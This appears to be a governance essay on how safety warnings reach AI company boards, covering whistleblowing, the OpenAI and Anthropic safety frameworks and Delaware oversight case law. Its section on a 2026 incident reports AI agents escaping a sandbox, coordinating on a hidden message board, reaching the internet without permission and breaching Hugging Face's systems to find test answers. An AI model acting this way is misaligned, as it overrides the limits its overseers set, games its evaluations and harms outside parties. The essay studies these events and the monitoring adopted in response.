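David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned a month later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, quotes his argument that the company's trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, which does not contradict anything he wrote. His resignation also meant that the company had lost the person best placed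 to tell directors how it prepared its launch reports, which they would need to know to test his claim.

### Signing an open letter

Employees took little personal risk by signing the largest staff letter of 2026, because some of their own companies' leaders signed it too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later passed 1,300. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

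The 2026 signatories appealed to a government rather than to their boards because, they argued, competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. In the Right to Warn letter, by contrast, a small group asked for commitments that each company could have made by itself. One of the 2026 signatories, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, did add a comment that a board could act on, saying he wanted laboratories to begin designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

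A letter of this kind can still show directors what staff think. Three former OpenAI employees later put the number of signatories from OpenAI at 394, far more people than are likely to raise any one concern with a board through a reporting channel. But a signature gives directors no information about a particular model, and it doesn't commit the signer to do anything if the request fails. The 2023 staff petition at OpenAI put far more pressure on directors because the signers threatened to leave.

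Nolan writes that in the summer of 2026, partly in response to the staff letter and the wider alarm, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Huamani describes a narrower step, a pause in some evaluations while the companies added monitoring and guardrails. Both reporters attribute these decisions to the companies and not to their boards, so the pauses are weak evidence that a letter can influence directors. OpenAI told journalists that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

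### Going to a regulator or a journalist

A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, and managers would find it hard to hide either from the board. But it is hard for an employee to get a regulator's attention. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Many of those tips presumably deserved no action. An employee of an AI company also has to find an agency with authority over the danger in question.

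Shane Jones, who worked at Microsoft, went outside the company after raising concerns about Copilot Designer, an image generator that could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He wrote to the US Senate and the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. AIWI reports that Microsoft has since updated some safety features but never took the product off the market. This is a typical partial success, and managers could have made the changes without any director taking part.

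Journalists are quicker, and they can withhold a source's name. AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders had raised concerns anonymously through the press. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. In one case from April 2025, insiders said OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions of the models than the ones it released. Ines has the same kind of worry. If her company's directors had read that story, they might have asked management which version of the model its report described.

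Press reports can also draw in people that a board has to answer. After reporters published an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. Meta's legal team, engineering staff and chief ethicist had approved the document, so an employee who objected would have had to complain to some of the teams that had approved it.

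Staff who leak anonymously can still be identified. In another of the sixteen cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen the information in a news article. Companies have a legitimate reason to investigate leaks of their secrets, but staff know that the same tool would identify someone who had leaked a safety problem as easily as someone who had sold a trade secret.

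### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety and published 22, of which sixteen are anonymous and six name the insider. All six named people tried internal channels before going outside, and in every case the company changed something. Three later founded organisations, and one still works for the same company. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains out of work.

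These results are less encouraging than they look. Only Kokotajlo comes from one of the specialist laboratories. The others worked at Facebook, Google, Tesla and Microsoft, on matters that could be far from frontier models, such as a search engine for China. AIWI relied on public sources and didn't contact the companies. People who report a problem without any effect are also less likely to become well known, so the finding that something changed in every case may mostly reflect which cases become famous, and be a poor guide to Ines's odds.

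Beri and Baker looked beyond AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries from 1978 to 2020, and filled in 58 pieces of information about each. Where they could not establish a fact for every case, they gave a range:

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had at least partly moral reasons | At least 87% |
| Made their first report inside the organisation | 50% |
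| Made their last report to an outside party | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harmed their careers | 43–57% |
| Helped their careers | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those later had their identities exposed. Beri and Baker attribute the low number mainly to their choice of famous cases, since an unnamed source makes a weaker news story, and partly to the stress whistleblowers are under when they decide. In AIWI's collection, 16 of 22 (73%) were anonymous because AIWI looked for anonymous press reports. Since the choice of cases affected both figures, neither can be used to estimate what a typical AI employee would do.

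The finding that staff raise concerns internally before going outside is more trustworthy. Beri and Baker cite a separate study that found the same pattern without relying on famous cases, and AIWI's six named insiders also fit it. It is useful for boards to know that many people who talk to a newspaper raised their concerns internally first, although half of this sample did not.

The retaliation figures probably do not apply directly to AI companies. Most of the cases came from very large organisations, many of them in government, and fraud was the most common kind of wrongdoing. The sample also leaves out everyone whose report achieved nothing. A skilled AI researcher can often find another job quickly, which makes dismissal less harmful, but Beri and Baker note that the industry is close-knit and that a whistleblower may be giving up unusually high pay.

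### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the independent evaluation group that OpenAI asked to examine the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

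A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They deny leaking to the press and say they believe they stayed within the scope of their jobs. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says the IT department failed to remove the access when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring and, according to the letter, did so in discussion with board members and senior executives.

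That last detail is unusual. If it is accurate, a researcher was in direct contact with directors about a safety problem and still lost his job, though this doesn't show that the contact was the reason. The letter also mentions rumours that a "board-level memo" was shared, but the three say nobody ever put that allegation to them.

OpenAI said on X that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. Both accounts could be true if he shared something he was allowed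 to discuss only in part.

Employers often keep the details of a dismissal private, sometimes to protect the person dismissed, but here the silence leaves other staff unsure what is allowed. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are not neutral judges of that, but a researcher who works with outside evaluators would want to know what Korbak did wrong in order to avoid doing the same. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations, which would be worth doing whichever side is right about the dismissals.

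The letter also gave the committee something it could check without relying on either account. Directors could ask for the investigation's findings, compare them with the written rules in force at the time and hear from the three directly. The early public replies that Forlini and ABC News reported came from the company, not the committee.

### When the company has a good answer

Companies can reasonably object to treating every concern as an ignored warning. Staff disagree with one another, so an executive who overrules one safety researcher may be taking the advice of another, and the one who was overruled is more likely to write a public letter about it. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have also argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because stronger models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. They accept that the consequences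 can be worse when those models fail to do so, so people can honestly disagree about a particular release.

Leaks can also do damage. A description of a weakness in a model's safeguards helps anyone who wants to exploit it, and a reporter may not know which details are dangerous. Leaks can set back safety work too. In September 2026 The Information published an article about a supposedly less monitorable design behind OpenAI's Astra model. Korbak and colleagues say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. Evaluators such as METR depend on companies sharing sensitive material, and a company that fears leaks will share less.

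Managers also investigate some concerns and rightly reject them, as Ines's manager might after repeating her tests. These cases almost never become public, and Beri and Baker could not have found them in lists of notable whistleblowers. We therefore can't tell from the published evidence how often companies are right to reject a concern. Directors can ask management which concerns it rejected and why, but they have no comparable way to learn about the ones that staff kept to themselves.

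## How a warning moves through management and where it can stop

When staff raise a concern before a release, it usually enters a process that managers run under the company's safety framework. The framework determines who tests the model, who interprets the results and who decides. It also affects how much of this the board sees.

### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each dangerous ability it tracks. A model with "High" capability could significantly worsen an existing danger, and one with "Critical" capability could create a danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them during development as well.

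Staff first run a set of automated tests. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how others interpret those results. If Ines worked under these rules, her forty answers would belong in that report, but she would depend on whoever writes it to include them. She might also find a gap in the rules about which models need a report. Every new frontier model needs one before external release, but an incremental update needs one only if its abilities have grown unexpectedly and significantly, and someone has to test the update to find that out.

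The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that deeper research is needed. The group weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, rather than relying on a score alone. Staff also write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group can then ask for more evidence or recommend release, stronger safeguards or different release conditions. Under the framework, its recommendations should be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing severe risks.

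OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The group can only make a recommendation, even if an evaluator convinces all its members. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation so that it cannot "filibuster". There are good reasons for leadership to have the final say, since a company needs someone answerable for a launch, and a panel with a veto could block one by failing to finish its work.

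The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions or demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework does not require any of this before a launch. It has a fast track for the rare case in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly. This could matter to someone with nine days left, but it isn't clear whether an individual employee can ask for it.

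OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, for the narrower purpose of meeting the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not track as separate categories. It would also give Ines a useful argument, at least for a model under EU law, because it lists further post-training that materially changes a model's abilities as a possible reason to update the model's safety report. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who approves a release, but it does involve a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees these risks for EU purposes.

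OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited the Hugging Face breach and preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The 2025 version had anticipated an update before any model became Critical, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which placed Astra at that level on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 version. The first Critical model therefore seems to have gone through a process that OpenAI had expected to revise beforehand.

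### How Anthropic decides

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly separates risk assessment from individual launches. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in its methods and evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether development and release plans can go ahead. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

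Anthropic's directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of them, receive the Risk Report and the internal feedback only after the executives have approved the report. The feedback is still useful because it lets a director see where specialists objected to a draft, even if the final text doesn't show those objections.

A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that a company's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Requiring directors' consent here makes sense because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. If the executives do, they also decide whether the board gets a vote.

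Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one with all staff who have regular clearance. OpenAI employees have to request a summary. A wide readership makes it more likely that somebody in Ines's position will notice that a report describes the wrong version of a model.

### When a strict threshold distorts the test

A fixed threshold lets a company decide in advance what it will do if a test turns out badly, before a launch date and a waiting customer make the decision harder. Anthropic's earlier policy, for example, defined levels of capability, attached safeguards to each level and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

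Williams and Freund set out the company's two main reasons for the revision in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. One was competition, because less careful rivals could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. The other, which bears directly on what a board hears, was that Anthropic had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because that finding would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause.

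Such an incentive can work without anyone lying, because results near a threshold are often ambiguous and staff choose how hard to look and how much proof to demand. They may ask for one more study before accepting an unwelcome result but accept a welcome one at once. They may also fail to draw out the model's full abilities. In October 2024, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It judged that it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model. There is no sign that the threshold caused the omission. A busy team could have made the same mistake for ordinary reasons, which is why deliberate or half-deliberate understatement would be hard to detect.

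Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic faced a closer decision about whether Claude Opus 4.6 crossed a threshold that the old policy defined as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the model did not, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Incentives can influence subjective judgements more easily. In this case, however, saying yes would have added a fairly modest burden. Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

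Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was much more worried about the higher thresholds. He thought Anthropic could not meet the security standards they required within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for a long time, or doing something equally drastic. He described great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. He also expected a long period in which a company could neither make a good case that the risk was low nor convince others that it was high. During such a period, a strict rule depends heavily on the few people who interpret the tests. Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, but his account of the pressure also reflected poorly on his employer.

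A company can also respond to doubtful results by assuming that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has done this with some models because it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Under such a rule, an ambiguous test result leads to more safeguards, and staff gain less by leaving the question open. The approach probably works best when the safeguards are not too burdensome. A company would be much less willing to follow it if doing so meant stopping work for two years.

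Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. Under the old commitment, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation more. They argue that a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still defends the release would provoke a weaker public reaction than a pause. They became more positive on closer study, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and partly because the old policy contained an escape clause. They also thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it would not fulfil. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

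Anthropic's current policy keeps part of the commitment to delay. The company will delay development and deployment as needed if it has a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In a close race, both conditions may never be met at once.

Under the old policy, directors could ask whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the answer had a definite consequence. Since the rewrite, they receive a fuller and probably franker report, but they have to decide for themselves whether it justifies a delay. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. This would give directors a fixed point at which to intervene without committing the company to a pause. It would also revive the old incentive in a weaker form, because managers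 who wanted to avoid a board vote would have a reason to find that a model fell just below that level.

### Three ways to lose a warning

A warning can fail in three ways. Nobody may realise that an odd result matters. Someone may realise it, but the information may never reach the people who could act. Or managers may understand the warning and overrule it.

The remedies differ too. Better monitoring helps people recognise a problem, and clear duties to report help the information reach managers. Neither helps much when managers have overruled a warning, because they already have the information. Only someone with authority over those managers can change the outcome, though sometimes the managers are right and their decision should stand.

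The three are easy to confuse after an accident, because investigators can nearly always find an early sign, and hindsight makes it look like a clear warning that somebody ignored. The Hugging Face breach included elements of all three.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. OpenAI later published a detailed technical report. The company had an interest in how the incident was portrayed, but it also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to assess the models' behaviour.

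The model that caused most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the steps before a launch gave people few occasions to ask whether it was safe. Staff had to notice the danger during training or testing and then find someone who could stop the work.

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has since traced the earliest related activity to 20 April, so the signs probably went unrecognised for about five weeks. The team may have thought the behaviour was a curiosity, since models often find odd shortcuts in training and nobody had been hurt. It is unclear whether the team could have stopped the work on its own.

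OpenAI had a written route for reporting such an observation. Its Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, describes an incident response plan that employees can use to report possible safety incidents. Other staff then judge how severe the incidents are and notify the right teams. But OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. An employee who isn't sure that something is an incident may not think to use the plan.

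On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. This is the closest thing in the story to an overruled warning, although the on-call staff may not have been managers.

The on-call staff's decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. The models' task was to find and exploit weaknesses in software, with some safeguards switched off, so activity that looked like an attack could have seemed a normal part of the test. Agents had gained administrator access to a shared internal system the day before, but responders did not find evidence of this until 5 July. But the word "advised" is a little troubling. If the on-call staff could only give advice, somebody else had the authority to stop the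 test and may never have known there was a decision to make.

The shared system failed late on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity. After an alert the next day, responders discovered how far the agents had got, opened a security incident and took the system offline. By then, they were evidently able to shut down infrastructure that the tests relied on. Within hours they had a rebuilt version running with the known weaknesses blocked. OpenAI reported one of the flaws to the software's maker on 6 July, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

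OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that time, or understand why the communication between agents mattered. But responders had found the board on 27 June, and another team had seen an agent using it a month before that. The warning had not reached the leaders who were deciding how to respond to a serious break-in.

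The security staff responded sensibly to what they thought was a software flaw. When an intruder exploits such a flaw, the normal response is to remove the intruder, fix the flaw and go back to work. But the models still tended to work together and look for ways around their restrictions, and some had been trained while the message board was in use. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. Alignment researchers might have recognised that the problem was with the models themselves.

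Stopping the test on 27 June would have given OpenAI two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, but it might not have prevented the breach. The extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to study the agents' behaviour. Even the far more alarming discovery of 5 July led only to an interruption of about two days and a repair.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have suspected that its models were responsible. Another alert on 19 July led responders back to the same kind of cybersecurity test, though at first they saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which recognised some of the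 credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI stopped the tests that day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

From then on, the authority to stop was no longer in doubt. Teams across the company reported regularly to executive leadership, and by 25 July OpenAI had halted all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. But an executive's order to stop is fully effective only if the company knows what is running. On 29 July, six days after staff had reported that all work with those models had stopped, OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family.

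Not For Private Gain (2026) called the incident the most significant test yet of OpenAI's new governance arrangements, including the board committee's power to halt releases. But the most important decisions before 20 July were whether to stop a test and when to restart it, which in OpenAI's account were operational decisions for staff and managers.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI expanded a system that monitors its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after such activity is detected. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, who can end the experiment themselves. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. At the time of its technical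 report, the company was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered the page.

The change in what happens when staff are unsure probably matters more than the speed. On 27 June an alert reached the responders, who investigated it but let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that nothing was wrong before letting it continue. The rule also makes clear that they may stop an experiment without first finding a more senior person. This could be valuable out of hours, as the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend.

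OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its methods for spotting this behaviour after it knew what had happened, so they may work less well against new kinds of misbehaviour. The monitoring also relies partly on models continuing to write out their reasoning in a form people can follow.

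OpenAI had been developing a company-wide tool to find and halt tests by type, and Control Room, which it announced on 9 November, appears to serve that purpose. About a week later, the company described automatic stops during research. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work halts without waiting for a person, and a separate mechanism can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

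Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. Researchers inside a frontier AI company compete for computing power, so managers will have a standing reason to monitor less once the memory of the breach fades. If staff pause several expensive experiments because of false alarms, they may also start to feel that declaring an alert false is safest for their own careers.

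OpenAI is also adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate, how severe it is and which teams must take part. It will clarify who may pause or terminate work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The need to clarify these rights suggests that not everyone knew who could stop the test on 27 June, or who should decide on 7 July whether it was safe to resume.

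Written rules may not be enough if staff never practise using them. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave safety drills lower priority and shifted its focus to continuous red-teaming. Red-teaming is good at revealing what a model can do, but it is less likely to reveal that an on-call engineer has found a message board and the leaders of the response have not heard about it. A drill that began with an ambiguous alert on a Saturday would directly test whether such a finding reaches them.

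At least on paper, the changes address unrecognised and stranded warnings fairly well, but they do less about warnings that managers hear and reject. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee have overseen the repairs, but OpenAI's published outline of the new protocol does not set a point at which directors must be told of an incident. If the safety, security and research teams wrongly agreed that an alert was false, the board might hear about it only after harm had occurred. A regular list of the most severe alerts after which staff chose to continue would be short enough for directors to read, and they could ask an outside evaluator to check a few of those decisions.

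## What the law expects directors to do about safety

Delaware law gives directors a duty of oversight. They must try in good faith to set up a way of learning about the company's central risks, and they must respond to the warnings it produces. They do not have to ask for something as specific as a list of overridden alerts. The duty comes from court judgments, and the leading cases concern payments to doctors, ice cream and aircraft. Their facts are still the best guide to what a court would expect of an AI company's board, since Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations.

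### How the duty developed

In the early 1990s federal investigators examined whether Caremark, a health-care company, was paying doctors to send it patients. The affair cost the company about $250 million. Some stockholders then brought a derivative suit, which is filed on the company's behalf, with any money won going to the company. They argued that the directors had failed to supervise employees.

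In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996) thought directors must try in good faith to make sure that their company has an adequate reporting system. The system should bring them timely and accurate information about legal compliance and business performance, but he left the level of detail to their judgement. William Allen led Delaware's Court of Chancery and was deciding whether to approve a settlement. He read narrowly an older ruling that seemed to favour the directors, in which the state's Supreme Court had held in 1963 that a board need not run a "corporate system of espionage" if it has no reason to suspect wrongdoing.

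Allen also made directors' liability very hard to establish, since only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the lack of good faith it required. Caremark's directors had done far better than that. Experts had advised them that the company's contracts were lawful, a board committee had reviewed an outside audit, and employees could report illegal conduct to a confidential hotline. Allen called the claims extremely weak and approved a settlement in which the company mainly promised closer supervision. He thought a demanding test probably benefited stockholders because it made qualified people more willing to serve as directors.

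Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this approach ten years later, in a case about a bank that had paid $50 million in fines because employees failed to comply with the federal Bank Secrecy Act. Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, wrote for the court that directors can be liable in two situations:

- They completely failed to set up any reporting system or controls.
- They set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning about problems that needed their attention.

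In either situation, stockholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty, according to the passage Compliance Week reproduces. The bank's directors had put considerable resources into compliance, so the court upheld the dismissal of the suit.

The 2006 judgment also made oversight part of the duty of loyalty, because a director who fails to act in good faith is disloyal, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) explained. A Delaware company can waive its directors' liability for damages caused by carelessness, as Caremark's charter did, but not by disloyalty. This means a company can't excuse an oversight failure in advance, though such failures are very hard to prove.

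### When safety is the central risk

Blue Bell made almost nothing but ice cream. Its tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. In 2015 its products made eight people ill, three of whom died. The company recalled everything, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

A lower court dismissed the oversight claim against Blue Bell's directors. The company had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections, and managers regularly reported to the board on operations. The court viewed the stockholder's complaint as being that these controls had worked badly. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the decision. Strine (2019) reasoned in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that the manuals and inspections showed only that managers had followed routine rules, at least nominally. Food safety was "essential and mission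 critical" to Blue Bell, so the directors themselves had to try to set up a way to monitor it.

This reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. A safety framework, a test report and an internal advisory panel are all management's systems, so directors who can point only to those have not yet shown any effort of their own.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and a second crashed in March 2019. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Zurn (2021) found the stockholders' allegations in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* "remarkably similar" to those against Blue Bell and let the main claim against the directors proceed.

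| What the stockholders alleged | Blue Bell | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee responsible for safety | None | None until April 2019 |
| Regular time for safety at board meetings | None | None until after the second crash |
| Safety reports that management had to send | None | None; the chief executive chose what to send |
| Warnings that stopped at management | Positive listeria tests | Employees' complaints and an internal analysis of possible catastrophic failure |
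| Good news that reached the board | A sanitation audit "went well" | Repeated assurances that the plane was safe |

Boeing had an internal body to review safety concerns, but middle managers ran it and it had no link to the board. In the summer of 2018, an experienced manager at the 737 factory wrote to the head of the programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". At a meeting, he said he had seen the military shut down larger operations over less serious safety problems. The programme head replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation. Some employees' complaints reached senior management, but none reached the directors.

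Zurn wrote that the lack of a route for employees "compounded" the board's failure to monitor. She also stressed that the gaps at Blue Bell were not a checklist and that directors have wide discretion to design their own system. A missing staff channel therefore counts against a board, but neither judgment suggests that it would be enough on its own. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes limiting this discretion by amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups. That would address the first row of the table, but the committee might still receive only good news.

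Zurn also accepted the claim that Boeing's directors had ignored warnings in the months between the two crashes. According to The D&O Diary (2021), Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, did not write to the directors about the first crash until a week after it happened. On 12 November The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about the software. Muilenburg told the board that the article was false. The directors held their first call about the crash on 23 November, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to delay their own investigation, and the second plane crashed a few weeks later.

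Judges decided both cases at an early stage, when they had to assume that the stockholders' detailed allegations were true. JD Supra reports that the Boeing suit then ended in a settlement of $237.5 million and some changes to how the company oversees safety. The judgments are good evidence of what a court expects from a board, but weaker evidence of what Boeing's directors actually knew.

### Managers have the duty too

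Officers, the senior executives who run a company, also have a duty of oversight. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) was the first Delaware decision to hold this expressly. Millard, Frank and colleagues report in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims* that stockholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of consciously ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court allowed the claim to go ahead.

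The court recognised that directors depend on officers for relevant and timely information, so officers must make a good-faith effort to gather it and to report serious warnings upward, at least within their own area of responsibility. If the head of safety at Ines's company received several reports like hers and deliberately failed to pass them on, stockholders might have a claim against that person. Her immediate manager is probably too junior to count as an officer.

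Such a claim would still be difficult to bring. Before stockholders can sue on a company's behalf, they normally have to show that most of the directors could not decide impartially whether the company should sue. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the stockholders had not shown this. A board that trusts its head of safety is unlikely to sue, and stockholders may not be able to sue in its place.

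The McDonald's directors fared better than Fairhurst. Goodwin (2023) reports that the court dismissed the claims against them on 1 March 2023. They had taken some steps in response to the harassment, and directors do not have to respond perfectly to avoid liability.

### How much freedom directors keep

If the directors of Ines's company heard her concern, discussed it seriously and wrongly decided to release the model, they would almost certainly not be liable. Allen wrote that a court should not hold directors liable even for a decision it considers "stupid" or "egregious", as long as they reached it by a rational process or in a good-faith effort to serve the company. He feared that second-guessing by judges and juries would discourage directors from taking worthwhile risks.

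A 2009 case about the bank Citigroup shows how far this protection extends. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and stockholders argued that its directors had ignored signs of trouble in the housing market. The court dismissed the oversight claim, and Strine notes that the stockholders did not dispute that the bank had procedures for monitoring risk. The court distinguished between failing to stop unlawful conduct and failing to see how large a business risk had become. Strine also cites a 2015 case about General Motors, whose conduct had led to deaths and injuries among its customers. That oversight claim failed because the company had a system for reporting risk to the board, and the stockholders argued only that the system should have been better.

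These cases offer little support for some of the concerns staff raise. A court would very probably treat a decision to stay in the AI race, Jacob Coxon's main complaint, as a business risk, no matter how many researchers objected. An oversight claim is more likely to succeed if the company broke a specific rule and the directors had no system for finding out.

Stockholders also need evidence before they sue. They can seek it through their legal right to inspect a company's books and records, and Strine praised the Blue Bell plaintiff for doing so. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses that boards should document their oversight in records they can give stockholders on request.

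Delaware narrowed this right in 2025. Stockholders can still generally obtain minutes and the papers that directors received, but will find it much harder to get emails. The change probably matters less for a claim that a board had no reporting system, because years of minutes with no mention of safety are evidence enough, but it could seriously weaken a claim that directors ignored warnings. Some of the best evidence in the Boeing case was an email that director Arthur Collins sent after the second crash, proposing that the board devote a whole meeting to quality. Zurn took the directors' own words as evidence that they knew they should have had safety reporting in place.

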